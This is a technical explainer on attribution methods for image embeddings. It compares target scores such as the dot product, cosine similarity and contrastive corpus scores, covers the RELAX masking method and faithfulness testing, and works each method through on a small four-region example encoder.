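# Explaining image embeddings: how the methods work and how their faithfulness is tested

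## What an image embedding is and what explaining it means

An image embedding is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred to a few thousand, that a neural network computes from an image. The network, or the part of it that produces the list, is called an encoder. Images with similar content tend to get similar lists, which makes embeddings useful. A search engine can store an embedding for every photograph and return the photographs whose embeddings are nearest to the query's. A clustering program can use embeddings to sort a collection into groups, and a small classifier can take an embedding as input instead of raw pixels. Multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures, also get their visual input from an encoder.

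Explaining an embedding means finding out what in the image produced its values. The usual result is an importance map, which assigns a value to each pixel or patch. Benchmark scores don't provide this information. Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2023) point out in *RELAX* that two encoders can reach similar accuracy while using different features of the same images.

### From pixels to a vector

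An encoder is a function f that maps an image x to a vector h = f(x) with D coordinates. Most encoders in the literature on explanation use one of two designs.

The older one is the convolutional network. Its standard example is ResNet-50, introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels enters as 150,528 numbers. Layers of small filters shrink it in stages to a grid of 7 by 7 positions, each holding 2,048 numbers. Average pooling then takes the mean of each of those 2,048 channels over the 49 positions. In the original classifier, one more layer turns the pooled vector into scores for 1,000 categories. Without that layer, the pooled vector is the embedding, so the embedding is an average of 49 local vectors. Splitting the average back into those 49 parts does not on its own give an importance map, because by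 this depth each position has mixed in information from far outside its own cell.

The vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, first cuts the image into square patches. An image of H by W pixels gives N = HW/P² patches, each P pixels wide, so a 224-pixel square image with 16-pixel patches gives 196. A learned matrix turns the pixels of each patch into a vector of D numbers, called a token, and the network adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position. The network also puts a class token, which starts out the same for every image, at the front of the sequence. In each layer, self-attention updates every token with a weighted mixture of all the others. The class token therefore combines information from the whole image, and its state after the last layer is the embedding. D is 768 in the "Base" model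 and 1,280 in the "Huge" one. The largest model in the newer DINOv3 family has 6.7 billion parameters and produces embeddings with 4,096 coordinates, according to *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025).

### How training shapes the vector

The design settles how many numbers there are. What they respond to depends on the training.

In supervised training, people label the images, and the network learns vectors that help its last layer tell the labels apart. ResNet-50 was trained this way on 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. SimCLR (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020, *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*) needs no labels. It makes two altered copies of each image by cropping, recolouring and blurring, then pulls the two copies' vectors together and pushes those of other images away. SwAV (Caron,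 Misra and colleagues, 2020, *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments*) matches each altered copy to a set of learned prototype vectors and trains the network to predict one copy's match from the other copy. DINO (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021, *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*) trains a student network to reproduce a teacher network's output on different crops of the same image. The teacher's weights are a slow running average of the student's. CLIP (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*) trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million captioned images, so that each image's vector points the same way as its own caption's vector and away from those of other captions.

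Most current encoders descend from the last two. DINOv2 adds a task in which the student must match the teacher's vectors at patches hidden from the student, as *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) describes. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, 2025) adds a remedy for patch vectors that degrade over long training. SigLIP, which descends from CLIP, scores each image–text pair separately with a sigmoid function, according to *SIGMA* (2026). According to *RADIO1D* (2026), SigLIP's successor, SigLIP 2, is the vision encoder in several multimodal models, including Qwen3-VL, while DINOv3 is strongest on tasks that depend on every patch, such as outlining objects.

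How SimCLR is trained matters when explaining its embeddings. The embedding is a vector of 2,048 numbers, but the loss is computed on a further projection of 128 numbers, which users discard. Chen and colleagues noticed that different crops of one photograph share nearly the same mix of colours, so a network can match them by colour alone, without identifying any object. Strong recolouring removes this shortcut. When they raised its strength from one eighth to full, the accuracy of a simple classifier on the resulting embeddings rose from 59.6% to 63.2%. The same change slightly reduced the accuracy of a supervised network, which learns from labels and so benefits less from the shortcut.

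Differences of this kind seem to show up in importance maps. *Finding NEM-U* (Møller, Igel and colleagues, 2024) shows maps of one photograph of animals for four encoders. The ears and face of one animal matter most for the supervised encoder. For DINO, the whole of every animal matters, and for SwAV and SimCLR, some of the background does too. However, this is only one photograph, and the maps' accuracy depends on the method the paper itself proposes.

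### Comparing two vectors

The standard measure of how alike two embeddings are is cosine similarity, the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

If u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), their dot product is 3·4 + 4·3 = 24 and both have length 5, so their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. Doubling u to (6, 8) leaves the cosine unchanged, because it depends only on direction. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. The pooled output of a ResNet-50 has no negative coordinates, so the cosine between two such outputs is never below 0.

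Wickstrøm and colleagues give several reasons for basing an explanation method on cosine similarity. It has no settings to tune, which matters when there are no labels to tune them on. Many encoders are also trained with a loss that uses cosine similarity, so it is the natural way to compare their embeddings. They also cite earlier work reporting that a vector's direction holds most of the meaning and its length holds little.

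A few coordinates that are large for every image can dominate cosine similarity. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have opposite second coordinates, yet their cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem when predicting how well each of 70 encoders would serve a language model. They used a score that compares which images are neighbours with which captions are neighbours. The rank correlation between this score and actual performance was 0.194 on the raw vectors and 0.782 after they rescaled the directions to roughly equal variance. A cosine of 0.9 may therefore indicate much less similarity in one encoder than in another.

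### Why methods for class scores do not carry over

Most methods for making importance maps come from work on classifiers, and they explain one number at a time. A gradient method computes how much the score for "dog" would change with a small change in each pixel. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's predictions and uses that model to estimate importance. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the score of one class and distributes it backwards through the layers to the pixels. For each method, someone must first choose which number to explain, which is easy with a classifier because each output is the score for a named class.

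Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, contrast embeddings with an imagined prostate cancer model that predicts a patient's risk of death with and without treatment. A doctor can ask about either prediction, or about the difference between them, which is the effect of the treatment. But nobody knows what coordinate 1,307 of a ResNet-50 embedding measures, if it measures any one thing, and there is no principled reason to explain it rather than coordinate 1,308.

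For anyone who compares embeddings only by their cosines, the coordinates are arbitrary in a stronger sense. Rotating every vector in a collection by the same quarter turn, so that (4, 2) becomes (−2, 4), leaves all the cosines unchanged, and a search returns the same pictures in the same order. But the first coordinate has changed from 4 to −2, so a map that explains the first coordinate now explains a different quantity.

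One could make a map for every coordinate and average the 2,048 results. Wickstrøm and colleagues use this as a baseline but warn that it is noisy, since many coordinates may carry nothing relevant to the image. The alternative is to explain a single number that depends on the whole vector, called a target score. Crabbé and van der Schaar use the dot product of the embedding with the original image's embedding, which is held fixed. *HiLRP* (2026) uses the cosine between the embeddings of an image and its mirror image. The older methods work on a target score, but the resulting map explains that particular score, and a different score can give a different map.

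### What a user may want to know

Explaining an image embedding can mean answering any of several questions. One is which regions of the image determine the embedding, in the sense that removing them would change it. Answering this question doesn't require a second image for comparison.

A person looking at search results wants to know instead which regions make two inputs count as similar. For example, a search with a photograph of a dog on a lawn might return a photograph of a cat on a lawn. The dog's face may influence the first photograph's vector most but contribute little to the match, which could come from the lawn. With CLIP, the second input can be a sentence, and the person then wants to know which regions bring the image's vector close to the sentence's.

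Another question is what a direction in the embedding space stands for. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) approaches this by computing the cosine between an image's embedding and the text embedding of every concept in a vocabulary. A high cosine with "grass" is evidence that the vector contains something grass-like, but it doesn't show which pixels are responsible. They could belong to the lawn, a green wall, or a dog of a breed that people mostly photograph outdoors.

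### Faithful is not the same as convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of explanations that many papers conflate. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. For an importance map, faithfulness is how accurately the map shows what the output depends on. If an encoder uses the lawn to represent the dog, a faithful map highlights the lawn, even though most viewers will think the map is broken.

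Jacovi and Goldberg's paper is about language, but its argument applies to images with little change. People cannot judge faithfulness by eye, because if they already knew how the model worked they would not need the explanation. Showing that users perform better with explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answer.

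Work on image embeddings has not always distinguished plausibility from faithfulness. Wickstrøm and colleagues asked 13 people to choose the best of six maps for each of ten images, and their own method and a variant of it received 108 of the 130 votes. This is good evidence that the maps are plausible but no evidence that they are faithful. Wickstrøm and colleagues also describe their faithfulness score, along with scores for overlap with human-drawn object outlines, as "proxies for human evaluation". That description is reasonable for the overlap scores, and Møller and colleagues say much the same of theirs. But it misstates the aim of a faithfulness score, which should not depend on human taste.

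Researchers agree less on what should replace human judgement. The common test is to remove the regions that a map ranks highest and see whether the output changes, but any such test relies on assumptions of its own. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because different tests can give different results on different tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg had already advised against expecting a yes-or-no answer to whether an explanation is faithful. An explanation is simpler than what it explains, so it will fail somewhere, and it is more useful to ask how faithful it is for a given model and kind of input.

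### An encoder with four regions

With a real encoder nobody has the correct importance map to compare against. A made-up encoder small enough to work out by hand avoids that difficulty. Let an image have four regions: an animal's face (A), its body (B), grass (C) and sky (D). The encoder gives each region a vector with two coordinates and adds them up, much as average pooling does with its 49 positions, except that here no region influences another's vector:

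A = (3, 0), B = (1, 1), C = (0, 1), D = (0, 0)

The embedding is the sum, h = (4, 2). The simplest way to measure a region's importance is to leave it out and see how far the cosine between the new sum and h falls below 1. Without the face, the sum is (1, 2). Its dot product with h is 4 + 4 = 8. The two lengths are √5 and √20, and their product is 10, so the cosine is 0.80. The same calculation works for the other regions.

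| Hidden region | Remaining embedding | Cosine with h | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, face | (1, 2) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| B, body | (3, 1) | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| C, grass | (4, 1) | 0.976 | 0.024 |
| D, sky | (4, 2) | 1 | 0 |

The face ranks first by a wide margin and the sky has no effect, as the vectors would suggest. Oddly, grass matters more than twice as much as body by this measure, even though body contributes the longer vector (length 1.41, against 1 for grass). Both add the same amount to the second coordinate, and body also adds to the first.

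## Choosing which number to explain

Most of the target scores that researchers have proposed for embeddings share one form. They take the dot product of a fixed vector r with the embedding of an altered image, either as it stands or after dividing that embedding by its length:

$$s(\tilde{x}) = r \cdot f(\tilde{x}) \qquad \text{or} \qquad s(\tilde{x}) = \frac{r \cdot f(\tilde{x})}{\|f(\tilde{x})\|}$$

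Here x̃ is any altered version of the image x, such as one with some patches hidden, and the map assigns each region a value based on its effect on s. The scores differ only in r and in whether they divide by the length, but these differences can make two scores rank the same regions in opposite orders.

### Averaging over the coordinates

If nobody knows what the coordinates mean, it seems fair to treat them all alike. The baseline of Wickstrøm and colleagues does this by averaging the gradient maps of all D coordinates:

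$$S = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \nabla f_d(x)$$

Averaging the gradients of the coordinates gives the gradient of their average, so this map explains the mean coordinate of the embedding, and r is the vector (1/D, …, 1/D). They also tried guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, and SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image. Both refinements still weight all coordinates equally.

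The four-region encoder shows the problem with it. Each region has a weight of 1 when it is visible and 0 when it is hidden, and the embedding is the weighted sum of the region vectors. Gradient-times-input multiplies the gradient for each weight by the weight, which is 1 here, so a region's importance is the mean of its vector's two coordinates: 1.5 for the face (A), 1 for the body (B), 0.5 for the grass (C) and 0 for the sky (D).

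Flipping the sign of the second coordinate for every image changes no length, dot product or cosine, just like the quarter turn in the first section. But the region vectors become (3, 0), (1, −1), (0, −1) and (0, 0), and their means become 1.5, 0, −0.5 and 0. The body's importance drops to zero, and the grass appears to count against the embedding.

The pooled output of a ResNet-50 is never negative, so nobody would flip the sign of a coordinate there, and the mean coordinate measures total activity. But a region can change which channels are active without changing the total, which the mean would not show. The final vector of a vision transformer has coordinates of both signs, so its mean does not even measure total activity.

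The experiments provide weaker evidence of the flaw than the example does. On SimCLR embeddings of photographs from the PASCAL VOC collection, the top-ranked pixel lay on a labelled object in 59.9% of cases for the averaged gradients and in 68.7% for RELAX, Wickstrøm and colleagues' own method. However, RELAX hides parts of the image instead of computing gradients and uses a different target score, so either difference could explain the gap.

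### The dot product with the original embedding

Crabbé and van der Schaar weight each coordinate by its own value. Their derivation starts with a classifier, where people usually explain only the most probable class. They propose explaining every class and weighting each class's map by its probability. If a_i(f_j) is the importance of pixel i for output j, the combined importance is

$$b_i = \sum_j f_j(x)\, a_i(f_j)$$

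Taken literally, this requires a separate map for every class. But many methods are linear, meaning that the map of a weighted sum of outputs equals the same weighted sum of their maps. With such a method, a single map of the weighted sum is enough. Crabbé and van der Schaar then put the coordinates of an embedding in place of the class probabilities, and the weighted sum becomes a dot product:

$$s(\tilde{x}) = f(x) \cdot f(\tilde{x}) = h \cdot f(\tilde{x})$$

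So r is the original embedding h, which stays fixed while the image varies. In code, this is a small wrapper around the encoder, and any existing linear method can explain the wrapper's output. *REPEAT* (Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to apply three gradient methods to a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

Weighting by the coordinates needs its own justification, because they are not probabilities. Crabbé and van der Schaar argue that a coordinate typically records how active a neuron is, so inactive neurons drop out of the sum and the most active ones count most. This argument works better for outputs that are never negative than for signed ones. Their other argument, which seems stronger, is a proof that rotating, reflecting or reordering the axes leaves the map unchanged, because none of these operations changes a dot product.

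In the example, h = (4, 2), so the face gets 4·3 + 2·0 = 12, the body 6, the grass 2 and the sky 0. After the sign flip, h is (4, −2) and the body's vector is (1, −1), so the body still gets 4 + 2 = 6. The four values add up to 20, the squared length of h. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that, for linear methods whose values add up to the score, the total equals the squared length of h up to a constant. For integrated gradients, which accumulates gradients along a path from a reference input to the image, the constant is the reference input's score.

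They tested the wrapper on two image encoders: a SimCLR network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and an autoencoder trained to remove noise from handwritten digits. They replaced the highest-ranked pixels with black in the digits and with a blurred copy in the photographs, then measured how far the embedding moved. It moved sharply after the first few replacements, and much further than when they replaced random pixels. Integrated gradients did best on both encoders. For the digits, they also retrained the autoencoder on images without the top-ranked pixels, and its error rose more than when they retrained it on images without random pixels. These results show that the maps contain real information, but random removal is a weak baseline, and the experiments did not compare the dot product with other target scores.

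The same maps can show differences between encoders. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained one architecture on the digits separately for four tasks: removing noise, reconstructing the image, filling in missing pixels and classifying. The correlations between the encoders' maps ranged from 0.31 to 0.44. They note that this is about the level of agreement between two people's eye fixations on the same picture.

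Summing over coordinates can lose information when each coordinate has its own meaning, but it loses little that a person could have used in the autoencoders that Crabbé and van der Schaar studied. These autoencoders were trained in a way that encourages each coordinate to track one factor, such as a shape's position or size. They trained 120 on each of two image sets, one of digits and one of simple shapes, and examined the one whose coordinates had the least similar maps. Even there, the maps of single coordinates were hard to read. One coordinate responded to an image but not to a very similar one, and several coordinates covered the same part of a picture. Stronger pressure to separate the factors made the maps slightly less alike on the digits and more alike on the shapes. Their explanation is that different factors can depend on the same pixels. For example, a shape's edges reveal both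 its position and its size.

### Whether length should count

RELAX uses the cosine with the original embedding:

$$s(\tilde{x}) = \cos\big(h, f(\tilde{x})\big)$$

Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both embeddings. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (Feng and Watanabe, 2026) studies all four combinations of dividing or not dividing by each length. It shows that dividing by the length of a fixed query vector rescales every score equally and so never changes a ranking. Likewise, in a map, dividing by the length of h turns 12, 6 and 2 into 2.68, 1.34 and 0.45, which keeps their order and proportions. Dividing by the length of the altered image's embedding, however, can change the order.

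This explains the odd result in the first section, where hiding the grass lowered the cosine more than hiding the body did. The body contributes three times as much as the grass to the dot product. Each region's vector has a part along h and a part at right angles to it, which are 1.34 and 0.45 for the body, and 0.45 and 0.89 for the grass. The body therefore mostly makes the embedding longer, while the grass mostly turns it. The dot product depends only on the part along h, and the cosine falls only when the direction changes.

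Each score can therefore mislead. Suppose all four regions are identical lawn, each with the vector (0, 1). Hiding up to three of them leaves the cosine at exactly 1, so each region gets an importance of zero even though the embedding consists entirely of lawn. The dot product gives each region 4, which is more sensible. But it also credits a region that lengthens the vector without affecting which images the embedding resembles. A practical drawback of the cosine is that its gradient is zero at the original image, where the cosine is at its maximum.

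The main argument for discarding length is that many encoders are trained with cosine losses. These losses ignore length, so it would seem to carry no information. The choice of cosine similarity also makes a large difference to performance. In *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025), contrastive training scored 65.98 with cosine similarity and 0.43 with the plain dot product.

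Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, show that a vector's length reflects how familiar the image is to the network. The gradient of a cosine is at right angles to the vector, so every training step makes the vector a little longer, and kinds of image that appear often in training end up with longer vectors. They trained SimCLR and a related method, SimSiam, on CIFAR-10. The vectors were slightly shorter for new images from the same collection than for the training images, and much shorter for images from CIFAR-100, which has other categories. Their theory concerns the vector that enters the loss, which in SimCLR is the projection that users discard, so the embedding itself may behave somewhat differently.

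A user who wants to know why an encoder treats an image as familiar needs a score that includes the vector's length. But blacking out a patch makes the image look unfamiliar, which may shrink its vector whatever the patch contained. A dot product would then wrongly treat the patch as important. Cosine similarity avoids this particular error because it ignores length.

Length can also be useful in applications. Feng and Watanabe trained a text search model called Contriever, and its score on a benchmark of difficult queries rose from 7.4 with cosine to 12.7 when they kept the documents' lengths. Cosine did better on tasks where the two inputs are interchangeable, a category in which they include CLIP's matching of images and captions. Their search experiments used text, so the results may not hold for image search. The safest rule is probably to explain whichever similarity the application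 computes. For a search engine that ranks by cosine, that is the cosine score. A classifier that takes the raw vector as input may also depend on the vector's length.

A map of a cosine may not follow the cosine's ranking, though. *HiLRP* treats the denominator as a constant when it distributes a cosine over the pixels, because otherwise the values would sum to zero. The resulting map is therefore a rescaled map of the dot product. In the example, the face, body and grass would get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to a cosine of 1 but have the same order as in the dot product.

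### Similarity to one group and not another

A comparison with the original embedding can only show what makes an image resemble itself. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, let the user ask something more specific, such as what makes this X-ray look like the abnormal ones. The user supplies a reference group C (the "corpus") and a contrasting group F (the "foil"), and the score is the difference between the average similarities:

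$$s(\tilde{x}) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \cos\big(f(\tilde{x}), f(c)\big) - \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{v \in F} \cos\big(f(\tilde{x}), f(v)\big)$$

Lin and colleagues show that this equals the dot product of two vectors. The first is the altered image's embedding, scaled to length 1. The second is a single direction, calculated by subtracting the mean of the contrasting group's scaled embeddings from the mean of the reference group's. The subtraction reduces the influence of coordinates that are large for every image. For example, if the reference embedding is (10, 1) and the contrasting embedding is (10, −1), the first coordinate cancels and only the second remains.

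In the example, let the reference be an image of grass alone, with the embedding (0, 1), and the contrast an image of a face alone, with the embedding (1, 0). An image's score is then the second coordinate of its scaled embedding minus the first. The full image scores 0.447 − 0.894 = −0.447. Hiding the face raises the score to +0.447, so the face, which ranked first in every earlier map, now has an importance of −0.894. The grass has an importance of 0.280 and the body 0.185. The body's importance is positive even though the coordinates of its own vector, (1, 1), are equal, because adding that vector to an embedding dominated by the face turns the result towards grass.

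Lin and colleagues compared four target scores: the cosine with the original, that cosine minus the similarity to the contrast, the similarity to the reference group, and that similarity minus the similarity to the contrast. They combined each score with integrated gradients, GradientSHAP (which averages gradients over noisy inputs) and RISE (which hides random parts of the image). The encoders were SimCLR trained on ImageNet, SimSiam trained on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-18 that classifies X-rays of bones and joints as normal or abnormal. Each reference group had 100 images of one class, and the contrast was 1,500 random training images.

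To score a map, they blurred an image's pixels in order of claimed importance (deletion) or started with a blurred image and restored them in that order (insertion). Along the way they recorded the probability that a linear classifier on the embedding gave to the reference group's class. A good map gives a high average for insertion and a low one for deletion. These are the results for the X-rays with RISE:

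| Target score | Insertion, same class | Deletion, same class | Insertion, other class | Deletion, other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the original | 0.704 | 0.600 | 0.330 | 0.433 |
| Cosine with the original, minus contrast | 0.730 | 0.534 | 0.307 | 0.472 |
| Similarity to reference group | 0.701 | 0.617 | 0.497 | 0.269 |
| Reference group minus contrast | 0.840 | 0.415 | 0.590 | 0.181 |
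| Random map | 0.624 | 0.629 | 0.406 | 0.407 |

"Same class" means that the explained image belongs to the reference group's class. In this case, the reference group alone does no better than the cosine with the original, and the gain comes from combining it with the contrast. When the image belongs to the other class, both scores based on the original do worse than a random map. This doesn't make them bad explanations, because they find the evidence for the image's own class, while the test measures evidence for the reference group's class.

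The full difference also scored best in nearly all the other comparisons. One exception was CIFAR-10 with integrated gradients, where its insertion score for images of the same class was 0.386, against 0.403 for the cosine with the original. For ImageNet images of another class, the winning margins mean little, because the classifier's average probability for the reference class was below 0.2% even with the best map. Lin and colleagues also scored the maps by the contrastive similarity itself, and acknowledge that a win on that measure is unsurprising. The classifier's probability is a fairer measure, but it still favors a contrastive score because it also compares one class with the others.

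They repeated everything with dot products in place of cosines, which helps show how much vector length matters. Scores for the full difference hardly changed; with RISE on ImageNet, insertion went from 0.456 to 0.465. Scores for the comparison with the original changed more. With integrated gradients on the X-rays, insertion rose from 0.631 to 0.696.

The groups need not be large. One reference image can be enough, and results were similar for all sizes from 20 upwards. For the contrasting group, Lin and colleagues derive how many random images, m, keep the error in its average similarity below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. When the embeddings have no negative coordinates,

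$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Keeping the error below 0.05 with 99% probability requires 1,060 images. Embeddings with both positive and negative coordinates need four times as many, though in the experiments the number of images made little difference.

The choice of images for the groups matters more. Lin and colleagues prove that the score for a mixed reference group is the average of the scores for its parts, weighted by their sizes. If 90 of 100 dog photographs show a dog on a lawn, the map mostly explains similarity to dogs on lawns. It may therefore highlight grass, which the user may read as evidence of a dog. The method also produces a map even when the encoder has learned nothing about the reference group, a limitation that Lin and colleagues call fundamental.

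### Another view, another image or a caption

The reference can also be a single item. If r is the embedding of an altered copy of the same photograph, the map shows what the encoder still recognises after the alteration. Lin and colleagues explained altered copies of a photograph of an English springer spaniel, with the original as the reference and random images as the contrast. The dog's face stood out in the flipped, cropped, grey and recoloured copies, and a classifier labelled them all correctly. In a copy rotated by 90 degrees, which SimCLR's training did not include, the body stood out and the classifier labelled the copy "llama". They show only a few such photographs, so this is more an illustration than a test.

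With a different image as the reference, the map explains a match. Suppose a search with the example image returns a picture whose embedding is (1, 3). The dot products of the region vectors with this embedding are 3 for the face, 4 for the body, 3 for the grass and 0 for the sky. The face contributes only 3 of the 10 points here, down from 12 of 20 in the comparison with the original. A map of the query's own embedding would not explain the match, as with the dog and the cat on their lawns. Even the right score gives a map of only one image at a time, and it cannot show which region of one picture matches which region of the other.

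For CLIP, r can be the embedding of a caption. *HiLRP* reports a cosine of 0.33 between a photograph of a koala and its matching caption, and 0.20 between the same photograph and "a photo of a car". The figures are 0.32 and 0.19 for a panda, and 0.31 and 0.20 for an owl. The unrelated caption's cosine is about 60% of the matching caption's, so a map of the plain cosine may largely explain what the photograph has in common with any caption.

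Subtracting the similarity to other captions addresses this. Lin and colleagues used "This is a photo of a P" as the reference caption, where P names an object. For the contrast, they replaced P with another word or with each of the other CIFAR-100 classes. In a picture with a bicycle and a car, the map highlighted whichever one the caption named. Other maps separated a bee from a flower and a dog from a cat, whereas using the cosine with the original image's embedding mostly gave scattered maps. These results again come from a handful of pictures.

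### Matching the score to the question

The table lists the score that fits each question. None of the questions calls for the average of the coordinates.

| What the user wants to know | Target score | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Which regions produce this embedding, including its length? | Dot product with the original embedding | Regions that only lengthen the vector get credit |
| Which regions give the embedding its direction? | Cosine with the original embedding | Repeated content can get no credit |
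| What makes the image resemble this group and not that one? | Average cosine with the first group minus average cosine with the second | The map depends on which images the user puts in the groups |
| What does the encoder still recognise after an alteration? | Cosine of the altered copy with the original, minus average cosine with random images | The map may follow the dot product if the method treats the lengths as constants |
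| Why did a search return this image? | The similarity that the search engine computes, with the other image fixed | The map covers only one of the two images |
| Why does the image match this caption? | Cosine with the caption minus average cosine with other captions | Without the subtraction, much of the score is common to all captions |

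## Hiding parts of the image and comparing embeddings

The cosine similarity between an altered image's embedding and the original's has zero gradient at the original image, so explaining it requires larger changes to the pixels. RELAX, by Wickstrøm and colleagues, adapts RISE from class scores to embeddings. It hides large random parts of the image thousands of times and records how similar each altered image's embedding is to the original's.

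### How RELAX makes a map

For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells and set each cell at random to 1 (keep) or 0 (hide).
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 with bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells into each other, and cut a 224 by 224 window out of it at a random position. This is the mask, with values from 0 to 1.
3. Multiply every pixel by its mask value and run the encoder on the result.
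4. Compute the cosine between this embedding and the original one.
5. Repeat with new masks, 3,000 in the experiments, and give each pixel the average of the cosines, weighted by the pixel's own mask value.

The coarse grid allows a mask to hide a whole object. If each pixel were masked independently at random, every mask would be a fine speckle that left part of every object visible. Wickstrøm and colleagues tried this, and the resulting maps failed to explain the embedding. The random shift moves the cell borders from mask to mask, so they don't show up as blocks in the map.

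They also tried hiding square blocks of a fixed size, but rejected this because the right size depends on the objects in the picture. In their own tests, however, blocks of size 50 beat the smooth masks in 10 of 18 comparisons and tied in one, with no tuning for individual images. The comparisons covered three encoders, two photo collections and three measures of overlap with labelled objects.

RELAX needs only the encoder's outputs, not its gradients or inner layers, so it works on any function that turns an image into a vector. Wickstrøm and colleagues applied it to HOG, a hand-designed method from 2005 that describes an image by the directions of its edges. In a photograph of a cat on a staircase, the HOG map emphasised a cord running along the stairs, while the maps for SimCLR and SwAV centred on the cat.

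The paper contains two versions of the final average. Wickstrøm and colleagues define the importance of the pixel in row i and column j as

$$\bar{R}_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} s(h, \bar{h}_n)\, M_{ij}(n)$$

where s is the cosine, h̄ₙ is the embedding of the image under mask n, and M_ij(n) is the pixel's value in that mask. The published pseudocode, which implements the version behind all the experiments, divides by the sum of the mask values instead of N:

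$$\bar{R}_{ij} = \frac{\sum_n s(h, \bar{h}_n)\, M_{ij}(n)}{\sum_n M_{ij}(n)}$$

Only the second formula is a true weighted average, because the first also depends on how often the masks happened to keep the pixel. Suppose that 60 of 100 masks keep a patch of sky, with an average cosine of 0.76, and 50 keep a patch of grass, with an average of 0.81. The first formula gives the sky 0.46 and the grass 0.41, so the sky ranks higher only because more masks kept it. The second gives 0.76 and 0.81, so the grass ranks higher. With enough masks, every pixel is visible about equally often, and the two formulas produce the same ranking.

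### What the average measures

Wickstrøm and colleagues offer two ways to read the formula. The first treats the cosine as a kernel, meaning a similarity that equals a dot product after both inputs are transformed, in this case by scaling each vector to length 1. An average of dot products with one fixed vector equals the dot product with the average. A pixel's RELAX score is therefore the dot product between the original image's scaled embedding and a weighted average of the masked images' scaled embeddings, with more weight on the masked images in which the pixel is visible. A pixel is important if the masked images that show it have embeddings that are, on average, close to the original's.

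In the second, statistical reading, a pixel's importance is proportional to an estimate of how dense the embeddings of images showing that pixel are near the original embedding. The theorem behind this reading assumes a similarity function suitable for estimating densities, which should decrease with distance. Cosine similarity stays the same when a vector only gets longer, so this reading makes sense at most for vectors scaled to length 1.

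### The four-region example over all masks

The encoder from the first section has only four regions, so we can test all 16 possible masks instead of sampling. The sky's vector is (0, 0), so every combination of the other three regions has the same cosine with and without the sky. A blank image's embedding has no direction, so we set its cosine to 0.

| Visible, with or without sky | Embedding | Cosine with h |
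|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Face | (3, 0) | 0.894 |
| Body | (1, 1) | 0.949 |
| Grass | (0, 1) | 0.447 |
| Face and body | (4, 1) | 0.976 |
| Face and grass | (3, 1) | 0.990 |
| Body and grass | (1, 2) | 0.800 |
| Face, body and grass | (4, 2) | 1 |

RELAX gives each region the mean cosine of the masks that keep it:

| Region | Mean when visible (RELAX) | Mean when hidden | Difference |
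|---|---|---|---|
| A, face | 0.965 | 0.549 | 0.416 |
| B, body | 0.931 | 0.583 | 0.348 |
| C, grass | 0.809 | 0.705 | 0.104 |
| D, sky | 0.757 | 0.757 | 0 |

The body now ranks well above the grass. Hiding one region at a time gave the opposite order, with the cosine dropping by 0.024 without the grass and 0.010 without the body. Both results are correct, but hiding one region measures its effect only when everything else is visible. With the face and grass in view, the body adds little because the grass already turns the embedding toward h. RELAX also counts masks that hide the other regions. The body's vector points close to h, so the body alone reaches a cosine of 0.949, while the grass alone reaches only 0.447. Adding the grass to an image of just the body lowers the cosine to 0.800.

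The choice of 0 for the blank image affects the ranking. Leaving out the two masks with an empty embedding (nothing visible, or only sky) would raise the sky's mean to 0.865, above the grass. A real encoder gives even a black image a definite embedding, and a random mask almost never hides all 49 cells. But some masks leave very little visible, and the cosines the encoder happens to produce for them also count in every average.

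RELAX gives the sky 0.757 even though the sky contributes nothing. A RELAX value is a mean similarity, not a change in similarity, so an irrelevant region gets the mean over all masks. This floor is high for real encoders too. When Møller and colleagues removed a random half of the pixels, the cosine similarity with the original still averaged between 0.68 and 0.79, depending on the encoder and the photographs. A value of 0.75 therefore doesn't by itself mean that a pixel matters, and values from two encoders are comparable only after subtracting each map's floor. The difference column in the table subtracts this floor, which gives the sky a value of zero.

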